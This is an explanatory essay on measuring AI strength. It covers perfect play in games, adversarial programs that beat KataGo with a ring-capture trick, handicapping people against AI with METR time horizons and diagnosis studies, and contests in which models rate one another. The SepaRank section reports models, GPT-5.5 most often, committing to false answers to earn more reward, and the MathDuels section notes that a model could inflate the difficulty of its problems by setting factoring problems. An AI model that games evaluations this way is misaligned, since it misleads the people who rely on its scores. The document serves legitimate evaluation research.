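The problems are a severe test because losing one point loses the game. Between professionals, one point of komi is worth only about 22 rating points, so KataGo could make many one-point mistakes and still be far stronger than any person. Its ratings don't show how close it is to perfect play either. On a scale based on self-play, the strong network is rated about 6,400 points above a small early one, yet the small network found 84% of the right moves in the easier endings.

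Strong programs are sometimes further from perfect play than they appear. Husna and Müller cite awari, a game of moving seeds between pits. The solution to the game showed that the two best programs, which people had assumed played nearly perfectly, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train a Connect Four program. Over 60 games against itself, the program matched the solver's choice on 78.5% of moves and differed from it at least once in every game. The solver scores faster wins higher, so some of these mismatches may only have delayed a win. Jones's best Hex programs did reach perfect play, so self-play training can produce it.

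Kong and colleagues also tried Chomp, in which players take bites out of a rectangle and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 by 11 board, the program found only 47% of the winning moves. When they added the solver's moves to its training, it found all of them in 60 games. The network could evidently learn perfect play in Chomp, but it had not done so through self-play. In Connect Four, the same change raised the rate only to 84.9%.

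### Signs from unsolved positions

There are no exact answers for the openings and middle games of chess and go. According to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), "No human or computer knows what perfect play is". There is only indirect evidence of how far the strongest programs are from it.

The share of draws is one indication of how close programs are to perfect play. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If so, every decisive game from the normal starting position contains at least one losing mistake. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela* counts 606 draws in 968 more recent games, or 63%. Engine contests often use openings that favour one side, so the lower share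 of draws doesn't mean that engines now make more mistakes.

Draws compress rating gaps, so a perfect player that drew 90% of its games against an engine and won the rest would be only 35 rating points ahead. But the share of draws between two engines doesn't tell us how often either would draw with a perfect player. Both engines may overlook the same moves, and a perfect player could choose the drawing moves its opponent handles worst.

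A program near perfect play has little to gain from extra search, so the size of that gain is another sign of how close a program is. Each doubling of Stockfish 14's thinking time added an average of 61 points between 10 and 80 seconds a game, but 39 between 60 and 480 seconds. If the gain kept falling at that rate, about 16% with each doubling, all doublings beyond eight minutes a game would add fewer than 200 points in total.

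However, this is the limit of what one program can find by searching, and perfect play may be much stronger. When Husna and Müller increased KataGo's search from 100 to 102,400 positions on the hard go problems, its success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, it still chose a losing move after searching more than 200,000 positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate, and gave its preferred move a 5.9% chance of winning.

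Go players put the question more directly by asking how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player. Before AlphaGo, professionals commonly guessed about three, but they had no such player to test this against. Three may still be reasonable for Shin Jin-seo, who won with two stones against KataGo on reduced settings.

That estimate now looks too low for most professionals. In 2018, Fine Art was about 350 rating points ahead of its challengers when it gave them two stones. If a third stone is worth about 300 points at that level, three stones would have made those games roughly even, and a perfect player could presumably give a larger handicap than Fine Art could.

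### Exploitability

All these measures are averages over many positions or games. A player's exploitability is how much it can lose, at worst, to an opponent who has learned its weaknesses. If v is the result that perfect play guarantees, and u(x, y) is the average result of strategy x against strategy y, then

exploitability of x = v − min u(x, y),

where the minimum is over every possible opposing strategy y.

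Suppose there are 100 chips in a poker pot and one player may bet another 100. That player's hand is certain to win half the time and certain to lose otherwise, and the opponent can't tell which. The player always bets with a winning hand and must decide how often to bluff with a losing one. The table shows the player's average winnings, including the pot.

| With a losing hand, the player | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Exploitability |
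|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Bluffs half the time | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Always bluffs | 100 | 50 | 25 |

Bluffing half the time is perfect play here, because it earns 75 chips whatever the opponent does. Always bluffing earns more against people who fold too often, so a player who did it would get the highest rating in a pool of cautious players. But an opponent who noticed would call every bet and cut the winnings to 50 chips.

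Poker researchers report exploitability because it doesn't depend on the cards or the opponents, as match results heavily do. It also measures the distance from perfect play without needing a perfect player to compete against. According to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), researchers can calculate it exactly for small games and find lower bounds for some larger kinds of poker. They looked for a lower bound in go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

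In go, a program's worst-case result is by itself a poor measure of its strength. A program that makes the same losing mistake every time can in theory lose every game, even if ordinary opponents would rarely reach that position. The difficulty of finding the winning strategy matters more, so Wang and colleagues recorded both the win rate and the computing power they needed.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

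The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. When searching, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal workings. It started from random play, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer go. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely.

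Training against a version of KataGo with that rule produced a second adversary that uses a different trick. The adversary builds a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
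|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 when it searches only 512 positions, over 600 points above the best human at the time. The estimate comes from a chain of games between programs, but even a large error would leave KataGo well ahead. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

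The adversary loses to amateur go players. A rating based only on its games against KataGo, where it scored 97.3%, would put it about 620 points above KataGo and more than 1,200 above the best human. This is an extreme case of the cycles that make ratings depend on which opponents a player faces.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program on the go server KGS, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won when giving that program three, five and nine stones. A professional who received nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Such a handicap result would usually mean that Pelrine was more than nine stones stronger than a program that top professionals can't normally beat. Other players have since used the method against Fine Art, Leela Zero and several other programs.

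### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

Their second defence was nine rounds of training. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges long rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They estimate that the new program played at the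 level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on ring positions | Trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
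| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The sacrifice trick took 6% of the computing power used to train its target, and the two attacks on the arms-race version took 26% and less than 5%. Nearly all the attacks were variations on the original ring, which people quickly learn to defend against.

The defences helped somewhat. Each one stopped nearly all the attacks it had trained against, and the long-ring attack won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. The vision transformer's result makes the type of network an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies it never uses.

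Wang and colleagues acknowledge that go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But their results show that a program can be hundreds of rating points stronger than every human in ordinary games and still lose to a narrow strategy. A rating list doesn't reveal this weakness, because the engines on it rarely use such strategies. A handicap match doesn't reveal it either if the human plays ordinary go, as Shin apparently did.

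A second measure, the computing power needed to train an opponent that beats the program most of the time, could partly fill the gap. In 2022, an opponent trained with about 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo won 65% of games against it when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and one trained with 14% won more than 95%. These figures are only upper limits, since an undiscovered attack might need less computing power.

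## Can people be given odds against AI on open-ended tasks?

Testers can give people odds on open-ended tasks by allowing them extra time, colleagues or reference books. In a study from October 2026, physicians with textbooks and web search diagnosed 36% of very hard cases correctly, and Microsoft's AI diagnosed 83%. Nobody seems to have increased such a handicap step by step until people and AI performed equally well. Doing so for long tasks would take thousands of hours of expert work.

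### What testers can vary

Research, programming and medicine have no stones or pieces to remove, but a tester can change what each side has to work with. The table shows whether six such changes meet the three conditions for a valid handicap.

| Handicap | Graded steps? | Does more always help the person? | Does the task stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hours | Yes | Until the person runs out of ideas | Yes |
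| A larger team | One person at a time | Only if the team coordinates well | Mostly |
| Better tools | Coarse | Usually, after practice | Depends on the tool |
| Reference material | Coarse | Usually | Mostly |
| A head start | Uneven | Not if it points the wrong way | Less so as it grows |
| A smaller budget for the AI | Yes | Usually | Until the AI can't finish |

Extra time comes closest to meeting all three conditions. A person who gets a week instead of a day can always stop early, so the added time should rarely hurt. But it may not help if the person lacks the one idea that the task requires.

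A team can work in two ways. If its members work separately and the testers keep the best result, k experts who each have an independent chance p of solving a problem will solve it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each expert has a 20% chance of success and they work independently, at least one of four will succeed 59% of the time. But experts with similar training tend to miss the same idea, so the gain is smaller, and someone has to recognise the best answer. If the experts work together, they can divide the task but must spend time explaining things to one another, and a team of twenty may do worse than a team of five.

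Giving people tools as odds raises a different problem, because the most useful tool for many tasks is now another AI system. A match between a new model and a programmer using last year's model could be close, but it would measure the new model's lead over the pair, not over the programmer alone.

A head start might be half a proof or a partly written program. Two head starts of the same length can differ greatly in value, because one that contains the difficult idea leaves only routine work, while one that doesn't helps very little.

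Cutting the AI's budget is the cheapest way to give people odds because testers don't have to pay them to work longer. Testers can limit the AI's time, its spending or the amount of text it generates, much as chess testers limit the number of positions an engine searches. An engine can still choose a reasonable move after a few milliseconds, but a model that runs out of budget halfway through a large program may have produced nothing usable.

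### Reference books for physicians

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, asks for information and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results on the day *Science* published the study. The hardest cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a second set came from American emergency departments. The scores below come from 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

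| Cases | Physicians' terms | Physicians correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | No reference material | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency cases | | 47% | 80% |

The Elo formula can put these percentages on a common scale if we treat each case as an opponent that the physician or the AI either beats or loses to. Going from 22% to 36% doubles the odds of a correct diagnosis, which equals a gain of 120 rating points. The reference material therefore cut the AI's lead by about a quarter, from 495 points to 375. On the emergency cases, the lead was about 260 points. These conversions assume that the physicians with and without references were equally able and saw equally hard cases.

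Breaking even would take a larger handicap, and a natural next step would be to put a panel of specialists on the human side. 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the study's physicians were internists and generalists, while hospitals give such cases to specialists or to several doctors working together. A panel of specialists would therefore be closer to what patients get. MAI-DxO itself simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

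A cap on test spending could serve as a more finely graded handicap. Each test in the simulation had a price, so researchers could limit the AI's spending on each case and let the physicians order whatever they liked. They could then lower the limit until both sides were right equally often.

Even a precise break-even point would apply only to the simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

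### Working to the same clock

On open-ended tasks, giving people and AI equal time is the equivalent of an even game, and the amount of time can decide who wins. In 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. METR compared human experts and AI agents at total time budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours per problem, with the 32 hours spread over several attempts. The best agents were well ahead at two hours. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and well ahead at 32.

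No single ratio of human to AI hours made the two sides equal, even on one set of problems. People needed more time than the agents to match a short AI run, but less time to match a long one. The break-even time ratio between two chess engines also depends on the length of the game. The RE-Bench agents are now two years old, and current agents would probably keep their lead over people for much longer than two hours.

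People and AI have also worked under the same time limit in programming contests. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students and OpenAI's system each had five hours to solve twelve problems. The best student team solved eleven, and OpenAI's system solved all twelve. Because the system's score was perfect, the result doesn't show how much harder the problems would need to be for it to fail.

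A contest held by the Japanese company AtCoder in July 2025 avoided that ceiling. The finalists had ten hours for one optimisation problem, in which a better program always earns a higher score. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won and OpenAI's system came second. Problems like this suit handicap matches well because the organisers could give people a second or third day and see when their scores overtook the AI's, without anyone having to judge the programs by eye.

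### Human working time as the unit

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In its simplest form the curve is

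P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length in human time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. This is the Elo curve with the logarithm of human time in place of the opponent's rating. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks.

The horizon does not measure how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

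The 50% horizon is close to a break-even point. If human times follow the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution, their geometric mean is also their median, so half of the people who succeed do so within that time. The AI therefore succeeds at the horizon about as often as a person given exactly the median time. If the horizon is 12 hours and the AI finishes a task of that length in two, it has matched that person at time odds of six to one.

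This reading and METR's average both leave out the people who never finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The choice of people matters even more. If METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time of the horizon is much less sensitive to these choices, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

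An extra hour of human time also adds more difficulty at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

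### Where the time horizon stops being informative

A suite of tasks can measure a model only if the model fails some of them, as Understanding AI points out. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. By February METR (2026) considered even this suite nearly saturated.

The effect on the estimates was large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second estimate. Cotra works at METR but doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Cotra's colleague David Rein also calls the measurement "extremely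 noisy."

The statistical method also matters more when a task suite is nearly saturated. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In May, METR added a warning to its results, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles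 every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, so the working-week figure is probably less certain than the early horizons of an hour or two.

Longer tasks will not remove the limit permanently. The method assumes that people eventually succeed and that the AI's success rate falls below 50% at some task length. An AI that succeeded more than half the time on every task people can do would have no finite horizon, just as a player who wins every game has no finite rating lead.

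### What one hour of AI work is worth: an invented example

Suppose testers want to know how many expert hours match one hour of AI work. The numbers in this example are invented. The AI spends an hour on each of 40 tasks. Experts do the same tasks with budgets of 8, 32 and 128 hours, with a different expert each time. Graders pick the better result without knowing who produced it.

| Expert's hours per task | Experts' wins out of 40 | Experts' lead in rating points |
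|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | −147 |
| 32 | 18 | −35 |
| 128 | 28 | +147 |

A straight line through the three leads rises by about 74 points each time the hours double and reaches zero, the break-even point, at 36 hours. But each lead has a standard error of 55 to 60 points, so the 95% interval for the break-even point runs from about 18 to 80 hours.

This fairly imprecise answer takes 40 × (8 + 32 + 128) = 6,720 expert hours, which is more than three years of full-time work for one person. At $300 an hour, it costs about $2 million. Halving the width of the interval, measured in doublings, would take four times as many hours and four times as much money.

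Cutting the AI's time would take far fewer expert hours. The testers could collect one set of eight-hour human attempts, which takes 320 expert hours, and compare the same set with the AI's work at an hour, twenty minutes, five minutes and so on. This would give a reasonably precise estimate of how much AI time matches eight expert hours. The testers could not use it to work out how many expert hours a full hour of AI work is worth, though, because RE-Bench showed that the ratio between AI time and equivalent expert time can change with the time budget.

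Measuring time horizons also requires human baselines, which take more work as the tasks get longer. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks already take 3,200 hours of specialist work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, so a suite of the same size for next year's models would need about 32,000 hours. Spending more can't remove all of the delay, because a 320-hour task takes one person eight working weeks, and the horizon would grow by another 40% in that time.

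### Tasks on which extra hours don't help

Some tasks have no break-even handicap in hours because people can't do them at all. METR's suite contains tasks that none of its professionals completed, so it relies on estimated times for these. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends testing AI on problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's own collection consists of open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check.

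When an AI solves a problem that people have failed to solve, the human effort already spent on it gives only a lower bound on the break-even point. If mathematicians had spent 3,000 hours on a problem without success, the break-even point might be 4,000 hours or it might not exist. Usually nobody knows how many hours they spent.

Epoch AI also recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster. Partial progress counts on these tasks, so testers can plot people's best score against the hours they have worked. If the curve is still rising when the money runs out, testers can estimate where it would cross the AI's score. If it has levelled off below that score, more hours won't produce an even match, and testers have to try a larger team or better tools.

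### A different break-even point for every task

A chess player faces the same kind of problem in each game, but open-ended work mixes tasks that suit AI with tasks that don't. In the invented example, an hour of AI work might match 4 expert hours on half the tasks and 320 on the other half. The geometric mean is still 36 hours, but an expert given 36 hours would win most of the first half and lose most of the second, and doubling the time would hardly change the overall score.

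METR's data contain a milder version of this pattern. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The largest difference may be between benchmark tasks and the work that companies assign. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

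Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon at that level of reliability will be short. But OpenAI too reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. A handicap measured on tidy, automatically checked tasks would therefore give people too large an advantage on similar but messier company tasks, where the AI may need no handicap or may even be behind.

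People still don't need odds against AI on work like the two kinds of judgement-based task in METR's update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Graders who can't tell which answer is better

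Contests with tests or scores avoid the need for human judges, but most research, writing and design has no such check. Suppose that a grader picks the better of two results with probability c and the worse one otherwise. If the AI's work is really better in a fraction p of the comparisons, the grader will prefer it in a fraction

½ + (2c − 1)(p − ½).

If graders pick the better work 75% of the time (c = 75%), an AI whose work is better 90% of the time wins only 70% of the comparisons, and its measured lead falls from 382 rating points to 147. In an even match, careless graders therefore make a strong AI look much closer to people than it is.

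An advantage of handicap matches is that random grading errors don't move the break-even handicap, because when p is one half, the formula gives one half whatever c is. But they make it harder to find. At 75% accuracy, the measured preference changes half as fast with added hours as it would with perfect grading, so the testers need about four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

Errors that favour one side do move the break-even point. If graders are impressed by fluent writing or a longer list of references, an AI that supplies them will seem to match more hours of expert work than it really does. Hiding who wrote each answer helps only if the style doesn't reveal the author. If graders can't follow the work at all, c falls to one half and every handicap looks like the break-even point.

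Epoch AI suggests using institutions where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews, writing contests and scientific conferences. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the contestants. Such judges have years of practice ranking human work, and they could mark entries from people given extra days or a partner the same way they mark any others.

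## Can AI systems rate one another where people cannot judge the work?

AI systems can rate one another without human judges when the rules of a game or a proof-checking program decide each result. People who couldn't do the work can still help if they only have to confirm one specific error. Votes are much less reliable, because voters who can't follow an answer may reward its length or style.

Chess engines can rate one another without a grandmaster judging their moves, because the rules decide who won. Research plans and diagnoses have no such rules, so some other method has to pick the winner, and the ratings are only as reliable as that method.

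### Games between language models

Kaggle, a Google platform for machine-learning contests, and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena in 2025 so that language models could play one another in public, starting with chess. According to Chessdom, the models received each position as text, had no tools, and played more than 40 games per pairing for the first ranking. Google later added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players must work out from conversation who is lying. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf in February 2026.

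By November the arena's rating system covered ten games, including bargaining and a word-association game for teams. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so playing 100 games per pair in each of the ten would take 190,000 games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that reduces this number by no longer arranging games for a pair once the order is clear. It divides the estimated lead by its standard error. If a model leads by 100 points with a standard error of 50, the ratio is 2, and there is about a 98% probability that the leader is really stronger. Above 95%, the scheduler starts to cut the number of further games, which reduced the total by about 62%.

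This is an efficient way to rank models but not to measure how far apart they are. In the example, the scheduler would already be moving on to other pairs while the lead could still easily be 20 points or 180.

The arena also combines all ten games into one rating, which gives each game the same total weight however often models play it. A model's overall lead therefore depends on which games Kaggle includes. Two of them, checkers and four in a row, have known solutions, so models that learn to play them perfectly will score equally on them. The rules make the result of every game clear, but the results can't show whether a model that bargains well would also do good research.

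### Tasks that a computer can check

Some useful work can be checked as strictly as the result of a chess game. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, so nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people wanted. Tests for computer programs are a weaker check, since a program can pass all of them and fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

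When a computer can mark the answers, the tasks can be rated alongside the models. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats each attempt as a game between a model and a test case. The model's rating rises if it succeeds, and the test case's rating rises if the model fails, so a problem that defeats strong models gets a high rating. The paper applies this method to six datasets, covering tasks that range from image classification and code to driving. Image classification alone involved a million games between 20 models and 5,000 pictures.

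In one of their driving examples, the best AI system is rated 2,041 and a human expert 2,252. On a difficult case rated 2,273, the system would succeed 17% of the time and the expert 47%. Succeeding 99% of the time on that case would take a rating of about 3,071, more than 800 points above the expert.

An AI system could therefore move well past the expert on this scale before it ran out of difficult cases. But someone has to know the right answers, and ratings from different task sets, like those from different chess lists, don't share a scale. For example, *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that look for the causes of data problems, states that its ratings are comparable only between models that had the same tasks, tools, prompt and budget.

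### Models that set one another problems

If people can't write hard enough problems, the models could write them for each other. Mathematicians once tested each other this way. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each deposited thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of his.

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) built a contest called SKATE in which language models set each other tasks that a computer can check. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, did the same for mathematics with 19 models. Each model wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. A verifier removed 11 badly posed problems, leaving 559. Solvers and problems received ratings on one scale, as in AGI-Elo. Each model also received an author rating, which was the average difficulty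 of its problems.

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which the other models solved only 63% of the time. Writing and solving problems are therefore partly separate skills. Xu and colleagues weight them equally in the final rating, which put Gemini first. Anyone who only wants to know which model is better at mathematics might reasonably prefer the solver rating.

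The most encouraging result is that the test gets harder as stronger models join. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 28% were missed by at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8% of the problems written by the other models. But every solver answered the same 39% of the problems correctly, so those problems couldn't distinguish between them.

MathDuels still needs a judge for disputed answers, and the judge was GPT-5.4, one of the contestants. If it shares a misconception with other models, it will mark their wrong answer as correct. Another weakness is that a model can write a hard problem without being good at mathematics, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, which it already knows and nobody else can find.

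### Rewarding disagreement instead of difficulty

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems with SepaRank, a contest that needs no judge. One turn goes as follows.

1. A model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Let y be 1 if that answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
2. Five other models see the question but not the answer. Each reports a probability p that the proposer committed to yes.
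3. Each of these solvers receives a penalty of (p − y)², so a confident wrong answer costs nearly 1 and a report of ½ always costs 0.25.
4. The proposer receives a reward that grows with the variance of the five probabilities.

Every model proposes once per round, and its score combines its results in both roles. arxiviq, a newsletter that summarises the paper, gives the reward as four times the variance, so the reward is between 0 and 1. These invented reports show how the reward works.

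| Question | The five solvers' reports | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| Hard, but some solvers can work it out | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.43 |
| About a secret | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| About a secret, with one overconfident solver | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.10 |

A proposer earns nothing for asking about a secret, such as "Am I thinking of an even number?", if the solvers minimize their expected penalty. A solver who has no information and reports probability p expects a penalty of ½p² + ½(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ½, so all five solvers report ½ and the variance is zero. The same holds for a yes-or-no question about the factors of a huge number. An earlier contest would have rewarded the proposer because everyone else failed, but this one rewards the proposer only if the solvers fail by different amounts.

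The protection depends on solvers reporting low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o mini was confidently wrong so often that its average penalty was 0.388, worse than if it had always reported ½. *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* (2026), Han and colleagues' summary, suggests selecting strong solvers more often as the contest goes on. That would also stop proposers from earning easy rewards by separating the weakest models from the rest.

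Han and colleagues ran ten contests of 20 rounds with 11 models, once with questions about what a short program would output and once with questions in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places both times, and GPT-4o mini came last. The program questions clearly separated the top two models, but the ordinary-language questions didn't clearly separate them or many other neighbours in the ranking. The contest was therefore less precise for ordinary-language questions, where a contest without a judge would be most useful.

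The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. This is weaker support than it looks, because models ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5 are easy to put in roughly the right order, and because nobody can repeat the comparison for abilities beyond those of the people who write benchmarks.

A more serious problem is that SepaRank marks solvers against the proposer's committed answer, which doesn't have to be true. In one case the question was whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and the committed answer was no. About 13% of the commitments about programs were false, and these earned 2.4 times the reward of true ones, perhaps because the solvers disagreed, with some working out the program and others answering as if it were a trick. GPT-5.5, which won, committed to false answers most often, 41% of the time by arxiviq's account. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to true answers in 97.5%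 of cases and usually explained its programs in comments, so the solvers agreed and it earned little.

The ratings therefore mix reasoning ability with willingness to bluff and skill at spotting bluffs. For questions about programs, this is easy to fix by running the program and marking solvers against its real output, but ordinary-language questions have no such output.

### Criticism that people can check

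A person who can't judge a 50-page proof may still be able to judge the claim that line 12 doesn't follow from line 11. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a contest in which an answer counts as correct if no critic can point to an error that is confirmed when checked.

One model writes a question together with its own answer, and all the others try to find a flaw in either. A single confirmed flaw removes the question, so the author gains nothing from a question that is unclear or that it can't solve. Another model then answers each remaining question. The author either accepts the answer or names a specific error, such as a counterexample or a faulty step. The two models may debate the claimed error, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel isn't unanimous, a person judges only that claim.

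Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. People spent about 90 hours on the 2,464 answers, or roughly two minutes each. The ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores from three mathematics competitions. Ratings based on some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

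The method couldn't be tested on superhuman models with human referees, so weak models refereed strong ones instead. The ranking stayed almost the same when GPT-3.5, by far the worst model at answering, replaced the people. In another comparison, GPT-5.4, used as the reference, judged 16% to 99% of answers correct, depending on the model, but agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's criticism, so finding errors was evidently much easier for the models than avoiding them.

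This is good evidence for bounded questions in mathematics. However, if every critic misses an error, the answer counts as correct, and a reference model may miss the same error. Researchers can rerun the contest when better critics exist and correct the old ratings.

### Contradictions

Testers can sometimes find errors when neither they nor any critic knows the right answer. If a model gives a 40% chance that something will happen by 2028 and a 30% chance that it will happen by 2030, at least one forecast must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030. Similarly, a chess engine should give a position and its mirror image the same evaluation once neither side can castle. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found contradictions in chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgements.

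Marro and colleagues applied a similar check to their own results. They compared pairs of answers to the same question where no critic had refuted either answer. In 4.2% of the 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was an undetected error. The contradiction rate was 14–18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models.

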